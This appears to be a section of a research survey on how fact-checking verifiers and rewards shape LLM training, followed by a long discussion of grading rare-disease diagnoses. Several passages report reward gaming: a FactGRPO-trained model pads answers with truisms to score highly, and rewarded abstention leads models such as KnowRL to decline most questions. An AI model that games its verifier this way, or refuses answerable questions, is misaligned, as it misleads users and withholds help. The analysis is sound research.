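*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapted the procedure to other kinds of text. It extracts only checkable claims, leaving out advice, opinions and fiction, and enters each one into Google. The search results must support every part of a claim. For example, the claim "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is inconclusive if the results confirm the founder and the year but do not mention California.

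Human annotators applied this rule to 320 claims and found that the search results supported 176, contradicted 9 and were inconclusive for 135. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" label. In their sample, that label covers 15 inconclusive claims for every contradicted one. VeriScore is still widely used, and is the main measure in *Only Say What You Know* (2026).

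### A million articles written from memory

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, kept the three labels separate. They had GPT-5 mini write an encyclopedia article about the engineer Vannevar Bush without access to any documents. The model then wrote articles about the subjects linked in that article, and continued following links in this way until there were about a million articles. A smaller model extracted up to ten claims from each of 1,000 randomly chosen articles and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject.

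Wikipedia had an article on only 567 of the 1,000 subjects. These articles supported 68.4% of the claims about their subjects and refuted 1.2%. The other 30.5% were unverifiable, meaning that the article neither supported nor refuted them. A verifier with two labels would have given an error rate of nearly 32%, almost all of it from unverifiable claims. If it had also rejected every claim about a subject without an article, only 39% of the model's claims would have passed.

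The next table groups subjects by how many links separated them from Vannevar Bush. The percentages for claims cover only subjects with a Wikipedia article, and the first row is based on only ten articles.

| Links from the start | Subjects with a Wikipedia article | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
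| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The share of the model's claims that were supported fell by 38 points on subjects that Wikipedia covers less well, but the share that were refuted did not rise. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the low support rate results from poor coverage, not hallucination (a model's invention of facts).

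The data do not support a conclusion that strong. A Wikipedia article can refute a wrong birth date because it gives the right one, but it can hardly refute an invented childhood friend or minor prize, since articles seldom state what did not happen. False claims of this kind are therefore counted as unverifiable. If all the labels are right, the figures establish only that between 68% and 99% of the claims were true.

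Other results from the same study suggest that some of the unverifiable claims are true and others are made up. The researchers searched 133 selected websites, such as other encyclopedias and government sites, for the 433 subjects missing from Wikipedia. They found usable evidence on 311 of them, which supported 57.6% of the model's claims about them and refuted 0.6%. A verifier limited to Wikipedia would have rejected all the supported claims.

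However, a comparison of three models suggests that some unsupported claims are false. On a sample of subjects that all three had written about, Wikipedia supported 88.6% of the claims by GPT-5 mini, 85.8% of those by DeepSeek-V3 and 79.1% of those by Llama 3.3 70B. The gaps in Wikipedia were the same for all three, so they cannot by themselves explain why Llama had about ten points less support than GPT-5 mini. Llama may have chosen more obscure facts. But it was also wrong most often among the claims that Wikipedia could confirm or refute (4.8%, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5 mini), and a model that makes more detectable errors probably makes more undetectable ones too.

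The labels are slightly uncertain. A human annotator reviewed 99 of the verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 of each kind, and agreed with about 90% of the "supported" and "unverifiable" ones. The annotator found only 24 refuted claims, so some of the 33 "refuted" verdicts were wrong. Mislabeling refuted claims as "unverifiable" would matter more, because unverifiable claims outnumber refuted ones by 25 to 1. If Wikipedia contradicted one in 33 of the unverifiable claims, the refuted share would rise from 1.2% to 2.1%, and the sample is too small to rule that out.

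### Different evidence, different ranking

A strict two-label check would reject many of the claims in Wikipedia's own articles. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare claims from 1,485 articles about people with the sources those articles cite. The model found no support for 26.5% of the cited claims in the main text. Only sources freely available online could count, and many articles rely on books or paywalled pages. The model also compared the introductions with the rest of the same article and found no support there for 19.3% of their claims. Dates and places of birth and death, for instance, often appear only in the introduction.

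In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues measured how much the choice of evidence affects comparisons between models. They reproduced five methods for training models to make fewer false claims. They applied all five to the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, asked for about 490 biographies, and scored them with VeriScore. They then rechecked the same claims against each person's Wikipedia article.

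Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, while nearly every claim that Wikipedia supported also had support on the web. When Wikipedia replaced web search as the evidence, the share of supported claims (precision) fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote at length, including from 35% to 14% for the untrained model. Two methods, FLAME and FactGRPO, moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it. Amatya and colleagues report that changing the evidence affected the scores more than changing the training method did.

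The web looks like much better evidence here than in LLMpedia, where up to three web pages per subject supported a smaller share of claims than Wikipedia did. The difference probably comes from the search queries. VeriScore searches for each claim separately, so it can find a page that mentions a single obscure fact. LLMpedia searches for the subject's name, which keeps the model's text from influencing which evidence comes up but misses pages that mention the subject only in passing. A fact can therefore count as unsupported in one study and supported in another, even if both verifiers can search the same web.

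Two of the researchers also labeled 300 claims by hand, using the same search results as VeriScore but without seeing its verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims. Among those, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so the search results supported about a third of the rejected claims.

These failures are separate from the gaps in the evidence. The annotators could not use their own knowledge, and when the search results did not settle a claim, they counted its rejection as correct. The 65% therefore includes true claims missing from the search results. The sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so it does not directly give an overall error rate. As a rough guide, if the same shares held for the untrained model's biographies, the evidence would support about 57% of its claims, compared with the 35% VeriScore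 reported.

None of the five methods clearly improved on the untrained model as measured by VeriScore, apart from a small gain for FactGRPO and a misleading one for a method whose biographies had shrunk to a few words. The reproductions used much less training than some of the originals, so they don't show that the methods can't work. The verifier also wrongly rejects so many claims that a real improvement could fail to show up in the scores.

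### Rewards that count supported claims

The problem becomes more serious when developers use such a score as a reward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) trains a model with a faster version of VeriScore, in the method that Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. They give its reward as

S / (1 + T) + a × ln(1 + S) + b × (relevance verdict)

where T is the number of claims in the response, S is the number that the evidence supports, and a and b are weights. The relevance verdict comes from a language model that compares the response with another one. The second term is meant to encourage detail, but the released settings have a = 0.

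Suppose a response makes eight claims and the evidence supports all of them. The main term is then 8/9, or 0.89. A second response makes the same eight claims and adds two true ones that the evidence does not mention, so its term is 8/11, or 0.73. Two false additions would have given the same result. When both responses are in the same group, training makes the more informative one less likely. Setting *a* above zero would not help, because S is 8 in both cases.

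A third response could repeat the eight claims and add ten truisms that any search will confirm. Its score would be 18/19, or 0.95, the highest of the three. The relevance verdict is meant to prevent this, but Amatya and colleagues found its weight too small. They asked their FactGRPO model for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model wrote that it had no information about him, then added that garden designers plan gardens and consider the climate and soil. This response scored 0.93 on the main term of the reward.

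True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies, at the low end of the range for models that wrote at length (36% to 46%). These counts support the conclusion that the reward gives the model no reason to stop making such claims, but not the researchers' stronger conclusion that the model is exploiting its reward.

It is also uncertain how well the method works. The original work reported that the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 25.9% to 47.1%. Amatya and colleagues, who used about a tenth as many training steps, raised it from 35.8% to 36.9%. Both results would count as improvements in factuality, but a model can raise its share of supported claims either by dropping false claims or by dropping true ones that are hard to find evidence for.

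### A reward that penalizes only contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, propose a reward that does not require support. They call it Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward. For a question x, a response y and the retrieved passages C(x, y), it is

r(x, y) = 1 if the passages do not contradict the response, and 0 otherwise

The verifier, a 32-billion-parameter language model, reads the whole response together with eight passages. It is instructed to accept information missing from the passages as long as nothing contradicts it. In the example above, all three responses would get a reward of 1 if all their claims were true. A single contradicted claim reduces the reward to 0, however many correct claims the response contains.

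Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO on questions that people had asked chatbots. They stored up to ten web pages for each question in advance. For comparison, they trained the same models with VeriScore as the reward. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Unsupported claims in long texts | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
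| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Contradictions only | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

AlpacaEval measures how often a language model judge prefers a model's response over a standard one. Training with the VeriScore reward lowered the model's score by 12.5 points, and the researchers found that the model had begun to write vaguer, more general text. Training with the reward for avoiding contradictions lowered the score by less than a point. On ten tests of general ability, including mathematics and programming, the model trained to avoid contradictions averaged 62.2, compared with 61.6 before training.

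In the short-answer tests, the model could answer "I don't know". After training, it gave that response to 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. When the researchers told it to guess, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so training had not erased the answers.

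The comparison with VeriScore does not isolate the effect of tolerating unmentioned claims, because the new reward also judges the whole response at once and gives no partial credit. Chen and colleagues separated these features in further experiments. When they gave partial credit for the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, the model learned to add correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Turning VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward also lowered the quality of the responses. The good results therefore came from combining tolerance with the other features.

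Under this reward, "I don't know" always earns 1, while any factual statement risks earning 0. The model still gives informative responses because it is penalized for moving away from the starting model. In one experiment with a weak penalty, the model wrote very short, uninformative responses, and tripling the penalty prevented this.

KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues examined, gives a reward of +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. For a model that is right with probability p, the expected reward for answering is 3p − 1, which exceeds the reward for declining only if p is above two thirds. The released KnowRL model declined 93% of 500 difficult questions, compared with 10% for the model it was trained from. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

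### Whether inventions about obscure subjects pass

A reward that penalizes only contradictions lets a model invent facts, without penalty, about subjects nobody has written about. If no document mentions a village schoolteacher, nothing contradicts a false account of her career, so the reward is 1.

The results provide some evidence that the model did not learn to replace contradicted claims with inventions that nobody could check. When Chen and colleagues tested their models, they used a stricter standard than in training and counted every unsupported claim as a hallucination, so the count would have included such inventions. The average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of supported claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Unsupported claims therefore fell from about 21 per biography to 5, although the reward had penalized only those that the documents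 contradicted. On a second test, which emphasizes rarely discussed subjects, the share of unsupported claims fell from 47.6% to 29.2%.

A likely explanation is that the model cannot predict which of its doubtful claims the documents will contradict. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being contradicted, independently of the others. A response with 21 doubtful claims then passes 34% of the time, and one with 5 passes 77% of the time, so the model passes most often if it leaves out everything doubtful. It can then do the same on subjects where nobody could catch an error.

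But the incentive depends on how often contradictions turn up. If each doubtful claim has only a 0.1% chance of contradiction, the two responses pass 98% and 99.5% of the time, so the reward barely favors the shorter one. In most groups every response would earn 1, and GRPO learns nothing from such groups. The reward then neither encourages nor discourages inventions.

Chen and colleagues also excluded from training every question for which they found fewer than three documents, because sparse evidence is often not enough to check a response. That was sensible for their purpose, but their experiment therefore does not show what happens when much of the training concerns subjects with almost no documentation. A model could learn from such questions that it is safe to invent claims about those subjects, and learn caution only for familiar ones.

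The training removed about 16 unsupported claims from the average biography, and some of them may have been true facts that the documents did not mention. The number of supported claims stayed nearly constant, which shows that the model kept what the documents could confirm. But the test only checks claims against the documents, so it cannot show whether the model also kept rarer true facts that they leave out.

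Developers can also leave unresolved claims out of the training data. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked a model's claims against Wikipedia in advance and labelled each one "support", "refute" or "not enough info". They trained a small reward model on only the supported and refuted claims, and this model then scored new claims without looking anything up. This avoids training the reward model to treat unmentioned claims as false, but its scores for such claims rest on examples that Wikipedia could settle, which may differ in kind. A second part of the reward uses a checklist of supported claims, so facts that Wikipedia omits still earn nothing from that part. Li and colleagues report a better balance between accuracy and completeness than with rewards based on FActScore, which consistently made models leave out more facts.

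### The case for requiring support

Some tasks call for the closed-world rule. If a doctor asks whether a trial report shows that a drug is safe for children, and the report does not mention children, the answer should be no, even though the drug may well be safe. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, argue that scientific claims need this rule too, so that a claim passes only if the evidence supports every part of it. Their open-world rule would pass any claim that the evidence does not contradict. They tested whether models follow the stricter rule. Existing tests make false claims by changing one prominent detail, such as a number, so a model can reject them by checking only that detail. They therefore built about 200 harder false claims for each of three collections, which cover clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. In these claims, the most prominent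 part is correct but a less prominent part is wrong. For example, a claim might report two trends in a chart correctly but describe the relation between them wrongly.

All eight commercial models in the April 2026 study accepted more of these claims than of the ordinary false ones. The table shows the results for four of the models on charts, where the differences were often largest.

| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | Harder false claims rejected |
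|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| o4-mini | 78.9% | 87.8% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 75.6% | 87.3% | 60.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 94.8% | 83.1% |

Gemini 3.0 Flash accepted 39% of the harder false claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 17%, but it also rejected nearly half of the true ones. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini to accept only fully supported claims, it rejected more claims, both true and false, and its results moved closer to Claude's. They conclude that the models differ mainly in how readily they accept a claim, and that neither is much better at telling true claims from false ones.

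In further experiments, giving the models a list of the relevant individual facts did not consistently help them reject the harder claims, but explaining how those facts fit together did. The models had the necessary information but often failed to combine it. Training a small model on such examples mostly made it reject more claims of every kind. Stronger models have come out since April, and they may combine evidence better.

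In these experiments, the evidence contradicts part of every harder claim, so a perfect verifier would reject them all under either rule. The experiments therefore don't test how verifiers should treat unmentioned facts, but they do show which mistakes an imperfect verifier will make. Under the open-world rule, it accepts a false claim when it overlooks a contradiction, while under the closed-world rule, it rejects a true claim when it overlooks support. A policy in training can learn to exploit false acceptances, as the mathematics experiments showed, so the closed-world rule is safer when the verifier often misses contradictions. Missed contradictions are a concern for Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, whose verifier judges a whole response in a single pass instead of checking its claims one by one.

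The strict rule does the least harm when the task is to answer from documents supplied with the question. *MARCH* (2026) trains models to do this. It splits each answer into claims, checks them against the documents, and penalizes the whole response for a single discrepancy. A model that adds a true fact from memory has not done what the user asked, so rejecting the addition is correct. The same penalty on a biography written from memory would teach the model to leave out true facts missing from the retrieved pages.

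## Rare diseases: diagnoses absent from the lists

A verifier may be unable to confirm the correct diagnosis of a rare disease, even though medicine keeps official lists of diseases and their codes. The disease may be well known but share its code with others. It may have its own code but no recorded symptoms or genes, so software that compares patients with disease descriptions cannot find it. Or the patient may be one of the first with a disease that nobody has described.

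### Known diseases without their own code

Orphanet, a European reference service, keeps a list of rare diseases. In *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition* (2026), Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues compared the 6,527 disorders on the July 2025 list with the entries in other medical coding systems.

| System | Disorders with any mapping | Disorders with an exact mapping |
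|---|---|---|
| ICD-10, the most widely used classification of diseases | 97.4% | 6.4% |
| ICD-11, its successor | 71.8% | 14.7% |
| MeSH, a vocabulary for indexing medical literature | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| OMIM, the catalogue of genetic diseases | 63.4% | 50.9% |
| SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for clinical records | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Mondo, an ontology that links disease lists | 94.9% | 94.9% |

A mapping is exact if both entries cover the same disease and neither is broader or narrower. Orphanet records looser mappings only for ICD-10, ICD-11 and OMIM, so the two columns agree for the other systems. In ICD-10, 655 disorders have no code of their own but appear by name in the index or under another heading. For most of the others, Orphanet's staff assigned the code of the closest disease they could find.

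A verifier that compares codes cannot tell apart diseases that share a code. If diseases A and B fall under the same broad heading and the patient has A, the verifier will accept B. Requiring an exact mapping prevents this false positive, but the verifier can then accept correct diagnoses for only 415 of the 6,527 disorders.

The choice of identifier causes part of the problem. Another 3,013 disorders have an exact entry in the ICD-11 Foundation, the larger vocabulary behind the ICD-11 codes. A verifier that also used those entries could recognise about 61% of the disorders instead of 15%. Orphanet had not yet finished the mapping.

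OMIM has gaps for a different reason. It covers genetic diseases, and Orphanet classes only 4,715 of its disorders as genetic. The number of exact matches is about 70% of that figure. OMIM also organises its entries around genes, so it may split one clinical disease into several entries or merge two that involve the same gene. A doctor can therefore name the right disease when the reference answer is the OMIM number for one genetic form of it.

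The number of rare diseases depends on the same choice. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* puts it well above 10,000. Lucano and colleagues argue that totals of this size count some diseases more than once because they add up entries at different levels of detail. Orphanet's list would grow from 6,527 to 9,784 if it also counted 1,084 subtypes and 2,173 groups of disorders. SNOMED CT covers almost every rare disease in the narrower count, but could cover a much smaller share if every genetic form were counted separately.

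The lists also change. Between 2020 and 2025, Orphanet withdrew 264 disorders and added 738, about one in nine of those on the 2025 list. Some of the additions came from reorganising old entries rather than from discoveries. Orphanet had also left out systemic lupus erythematosus as too common, but later added it. A verifier using an old copy of the list would reject correct diagnoses that were added later.

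### Coded diseases with no recorded symptoms or genes

A code is enough for a verifier to recognise the name of a disease, but traditional diagnostic tools need a profile of the disease written in the terms of the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary for symptoms and signs. These tools compare the patient's findings with each profile, so they cannot match a patient to a disease that has none.

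There seems to be no published count of coded diseases with empty profiles, but a rough estimate is possible. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* describes a knowledge graph with 4,281 disease-symptom links from Orphanet. Even if every link belonged to a different disorder, about a third of Orphanet's 6,527 disorders would have no linked symptoms. The graph may not include all of Orphanet's links, so the true share could be smaller.

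The lists are missing genes too, since the same paper states that over half of rare diseases have no known cause. This is consistent with Orphanet's figure that 72% of rare diseases are genetic, because that figure includes disorders that run in families but whose gene has not been found.

Jiang and colleagues tested how empty disease profiles affect Phenomizer, a tool that ranks diseases by how well their profiles match the patient. Their test patients came from published case reports, and curators had often used the same reports to write the profiles. The researchers deleted every link between a disease and a finding whose only source was the test patient's own report, then reran Phenomizer. The share of patients for whom its first choice was correct fell from 44.8% to 12.2%.

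For 510 of the 2,227 test patients, the deletion left the correct disease's profile empty. Phenomizer had diagnosed 70.4% of these patients correctly before the deletion and none after it. Among the other 1,717, its accuracy fell from 37.2% to 15.8%. As a control, the researchers deleted the same number of similar links that other reports supported, in 597 cases where this was possible. Accuracy hardly changed, so the loss did not come simply from having fewer links.

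Benchmarks made from published cases therefore overstate the performance of tools that rely on published profiles. They also overrepresent well-documented diseases. Before the deletion, the median test patient's disease had 52 recorded findings, compared with 12 for the median disease on the candidate list.

Hospital records fit the profiles less well. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* examined 4,306 records of patients with confirmed rare diseases. In 55% of them, software found at most one of the symptoms listed for the patient's disease. The software may have missed some symptoms and doctors may not have recorded others, so incomplete profiles explain only part of the mismatch.

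### Diseases that nobody has described yet

Orphanet accepts a new disorder only after doctors have described it in at least two unrelated people, or in two members of one family if the genetic cause is clear. A new disease is therefore never on Orphanet's list when doctors see its first patient. Nobody can count undescribed diseases directly, but old genetic tests give some evidence of how often they occur.

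Exome sequencing reads the parts of a person's DNA that code for proteins. A laboratory then looks for harmful variants in genes known to cause disease. According to *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care*, 55% to 67% of patients with a presumed genetic condition still have no definitive diagnosis after exome or genome sequencing. Laboratories can keep the data and analyse it again when more is known. They do not conclude that these patients have no genetic disease, which is what the closed-world assumption would imply.

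*Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies, which found that reanalysis diagnosed 10% of previously undiagnosed patients after about two years. *Genetic testing for diagnosing neurodevelopmental disorders and epilepsy* (Chang, Huang and Lai, 2025) found similar averages, 10.6% for neurodevelopmental disorders and 10.4% for epilepsy. Rates in individual studies range from 2% to 31%.

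These percentages overstate the role of new discoveries, because reanalysis also benefits from better software, new information about the patient and new evidence on variants in known genes. Some studies report the cause of each new diagnosis. *Diagnostic performance of automated, streamlined, daily updated exome analysis* describes a system that checked undiagnosed patients against updated databases every day from April 2019 to October 2021. *Systematic analysis of inheritance pattern determination* covers patients first analysed in 2020. Yoon, Seol and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic Reanalysis of Neurodevelopmental Disorders With and Without Epilepsy*, reviewed ten years of tests at one hospital. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Whole exome sequencing enhances diagnosis of hereditary bronchiectasis*, rechecked negative results from patients with a chronic lung disease.

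| Patients | Number of patients | New diagnoses | Due to a new gene-disease link | Share of patients diagnosed through a new link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental delay, daily reanalysis | 1,056 | 31 | 26 | 2.5% |
| Neurodevelopmental disease, first analysed in 2020 | 553 | 33 | 8 | 1.4% |
| Neurodevelopmental disorders, tested 2015–2024 | 175 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Bronchiectasis | 51 | 2 | 1 (suspected) | 2.0% |

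New links account for 0% to 84% of the new diagnoses, but for 0% to 2.5% of all patients. The totals in the first two rows may include patients who already had a diagnosis. If so, new links would account for a somewhat higher share of unsolved patients.

The other diagnoses came about in many ways. In the 2020 group, the software had originally missed 25 variants. Of Yoon and colleagues' five patients, one had a harmful variant in a region that the first test had read too few times, and another had a small deletion that a different test picked up. A third was diagnosed after doctors took into account muscle weakness in his mother and grandfather.

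Malmgren, Kvarnung and colleagues (2025) report in *Diagnostic yield of 1000 trio analyses with exome and genome sequencing* that reanalysis solved 32 of 97 cases at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. The number of disease genes the hospital checks rose from about 2,700 to 4,800 during the project. But the hospital also began to look for large rearrangements and repeated stretches of DNA, so the solved cases cannot all be attributed to the longer gene list.

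Researchers keep finding new links between genes and diseases. *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* reports that OMIM adds about 200 entries a year, and *Missed diagnoses* reports about 250 new gene-disease associations. Orphanet adds about 123 disorders a year. The numbers differ partly because linking a gene to a known clinical disease can create a new OMIM entry without adding a disorder to Orphanet. Reanalysis therefore finds newly linked genes for known diseases as well as new diseases.

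One patient in the bronchiectasis study seems to have primary ciliary dyskinesia, a known disease in which the tiny hairs that clear the airways do not work properly. The suspected gene was on no list, but the patient's younger brother had the same variant and similar symptoms. A verifier that checked the gene against OMIM would have rejected it.

The 0% to 2.5% range is a minimum estimate of the share of patients whose diagnosis could not have been on any list when they were first tested. It includes only discoveries made within a few years, and most patients whom sequencing fails to diagnose remain undiagnosed after reanalysis.

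### How a correct diagnosis gets lost in grading

A language model writes a diagnosis in its own words, so software must extract the disease name from the response before scoring it. The software looks the name up in a lexicon, replaces it with an identifier, and compares that identifier with the one for the confirmed diagnosis. A correct answer can fail at each step because the software may not find the name, the lexicon may not contain it, or the identifier may belong to a broader or narrower entry.

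Jiang and colleagues' lexicon combined the names of the 8,553 candidate diseases with names and exact synonyms from Mondo. One small model, OpenBioLLM-8B, had no recognised disease for 955 of the 2,227 patients. The experts' audit of unmatched names suggests that most are not correct diagnoses. The random sample included invented names and form mismatches, and about a quarter of it consisted of names at the wrong level of detail, real diseases without an OMIM number, and badly formatted answers.

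Correcting the lexicon did not change the first-choice verdicts, but this is weak evidence about unlisted diseases, because the test patients come from a collection that labels cases with OMIM diagnoses. The researchers had to exclude only 19 of the 2,246 test patients, some perhaps for lack of recorded findings. The collection never included patients with diseases outside OMIM, so the audit cannot show how often a verifier would mark their correct diagnoses wrong.

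*A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* tested its model, RareSeek-R1, in a similar way. The model named up to 20 diseases per patient, and software used Mondo to convert the names to Orphanet codes. By Orphanet's count, 333 of the disorders it lists have no exact counterpart in Mondo, so the software could fail to convert a correct diagnosis of one of them to its Orphanet code.

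The rules for broader and narrower answers differ between studies. The next table includes RareDxR1, a diagnostic model that Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *RareDxR1*. (They are a different team from the Jiang and colleagues who built the lexicon above.)

| Model's answer | Jiang and colleagues | RareSeek-R1, exact score | RareSeek-R1, hierarchical score | RareDxR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
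| Listed synonym of the confirmed disease | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Broader category | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted | No stated rule |
| More specific subtype | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | No stated rule |

Jiang and colleagues' lexicon also excludes any match that would change a numbered subtype, such as type 2 to type 3. This is sensible, since the types can involve different genes. But symptoms are often not enough to tell the types apart, so a model that sees only symptoms often has to guess the number.

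A language model judge doesn't need the lexicon, because it compares the answer directly with the name in the patient's record. It could accept a correct diagnosis that has no code in any system, as long as the record contains it. If doctors recorded the nearest listed disease instead, the judge would still reject the true one. The survey by Gupta and Joshi also found that judges tend to err towards accepting answers, so they might accept a wrong diagnosis when two quite different rare diseases have similar names.

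### Language models compared with traditional tools

Reese and colleagues (2026) compared seven language models with Exomiser, a traditional tool that combines symptoms with genetic variants. Jiang and colleagues report that Exomiser beat every model on every measure of accuracy in that benchmark. Their own experiment gives a reason for caution, because tools of this type can score higher when the patients and the disease profiles come from the same papers. They did not rerun Exomiser, though, so they have not overturned the result.

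With the overlap removed, whether Phenomizer outperformed a language model depended on the model. Phenomizer's first choice was correct for 12.2% of patients, compared with an average of 10.7% for eight open language models and 16.6% for the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two approaches also solved different cases. On average, the language models put the right disease first in 18% of the cases that Phenomizer got wrong.

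Jiang and colleagues therefore combined the two rankings. The score of a disease d is

s(d) = w₁ / (rank of d in Phenomizer's list) + w₂ / (rank of d in the language model's list)

A disease absent from one list scores zero for that list. For each patient, a small neural network sets the weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1, using signals such as how well the patient's findings match the leading candidates. If both weights are 0.5, a disease that Phenomizer ranks first and the language model omits scores 0.5. A disease that Phenomizer ranks fourth and the language model ranks first scores 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.625, so it ranks higher.

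The combination was correct for 20.0% of patients on average, and for 21.8% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On a second collection, of 624 patients with metabolic diseases, it was correct for 35.7%, compared with 15.5% for Phenomizer and 25.7% for the language models. A simple formula that required no training did equally well on this collection.

Judging by the published figures, the language models rarely made up for an empty profile, although they may have read about the disease elsewhere. The combination's first choice was correct for 20.02% of all 2,227 patients (about 446) and for 25.97% of the 1,717 whose disease still had a profile (also about 446), so it was correct for almost none of the 510 patients whose disease had lost its profile. Diseases known from a single report are probably too obscure for these models as well. The neural network may also have given too little weight to suggestions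 that the profiles did not support.

Other systems let a language model use the traditional tools. DeepRare (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is an agent that combines its own reasoning with specialist software and outside evidence that a doctor can trace. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* describes DeepRare's gains as modest and notes that the system still depends on converting symptoms accurately into standard terms. This conversion can reduce accuracy. RareSeek-R1's first choice was correct for 68.4% of patients when given their full records, but for only 19.2% when given just the extracted symptoms.

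A system that only reorders a tool's candidates cannot diagnose a disease missing from the tool's list, however well it reasons. Elmofty and Leser (2026) call such cases "non-retrievable". Jiang and colleagues' system partly avoids this limit because the language model can add diseases. Even so, the correct disease was on at least one of the two lists in only 55% of cases.

### What RareDxR1 learns from its reference

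Jiang, Wu and colleagues trained RareDxR1 on 20,901 patient descriptions, each with a confirmed rare disease. They built a thesaurus from Orphanet, OMIM and ICD to recognise different names for the same disease. A matching function accepts an answer if it is the confirmed disease's name or a synonym.

The researchers first use the function to select examples of reasoning. A larger model, such as DeepSeek-R1, diagnoses each patient. If its list contains the confirmed disease, the researchers keep the reasoning. If not, they prompt the model to find the errors in its reasoning, and give it retrieved medical knowledge and the opinions of other models until it derives the recorded answer. This produced 138,091 examples. Where the diagnosis was right but the thesaurus lacked the name, they would have prompted the model to find errors in sound reasoning, and RareDxR1 would then have learned from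 the result.

After training RareDxR1 on these examples, the researchers applied reinforcement learning. The paper gives no formula for the reward, but the task is to name the confirmed disease, so the reward presumably depends on the same matching function. The researchers sorted patients into four levels of difficulty by how often the model had diagnosed them correctly. A patient whose correct diagnosis never matched because of a gap in the thesaurus would land in the hardest group and be indistinguishable from a difficult case.

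The training worked well for listed diseases. The version based on Qwen3-14B named the confirmed disease first in 55.5% of 1,025 test cases, compared with 32.7% before training and 44.2% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It also did better on diseases that none of its training patients had.

| Patients with the disease in training | Test cases | DeepSeek-R1, first choice correct | RareDxR1, first choice correct |
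|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 19.2% | 28.8% |
| 1 to 18 | 544 | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| 19 or more | 429 | 51.3% | 69.2% |

The first row is encouraging, though the difference is only five patients (15 against 10). The result does not show that RareDxR1 can name unlisted diseases, because those 52 patients had diseases that were in the reference but not in the training cases, and an earlier stage of training had included facts from Orphanet and OMIM.

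In this kind of training, the model can never earn a reward for naming an unlisted disease, because no patient in the data has one as the confirmed diagnosis. It can still lose reward for naming one. Each rejection may be justified, since a patient with a confirmed listed disease usually doesn't have an unlisted one instead. But together, the rejections teach the model that unlisted diseases do not occur. A more tolerant verifier would not correct this, because the problem comes from which patients were chosen for the data.

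RareSeek-R1's developers similarly excluded hospital records with uncertain diagnoses from its training data, and the remaining 48,852 records covered 263 diseases. To add rarer diseases, they generated 34,666 artificial cases from recorded symptoms. This method cannot generate cases for diseases without recorded symptoms.

None of these studies trained the same model with longer and shorter disease lists, so they do not measure how much the gaps change a trained diagnostic model. Developers could easily test this by removing some diseases from the thesaurus and the training data, retraining the model, and counting how often it still named those diseases for patients who had them.

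Orphanet's list includes the entry "rare disorder without a determined diagnosis after full investigation", which could help with undescribed diseases. By one estimate from expert centres, up to half of patients with rare diseases belong under it. If training included such patients, a verifier could reward a model for concluding that no known disease fits. The reward would need careful balancing, or the model would give this answer whenever a case was hard, much as the models in the fact-checking experiments learned to decline questions.

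### The clinical case for strict verifiers

A wrong diagnosis of a rare disease can itself do harm. One of Yoon and colleagues' patients had a variant in the gene RYR1, which can cause dangerous reactions to anaesthetics, so the diagnosis may lead to special precautions in surgery and tests for relatives. A mistaken diagnosis would put a family through these precautions and tests unnecessarily.

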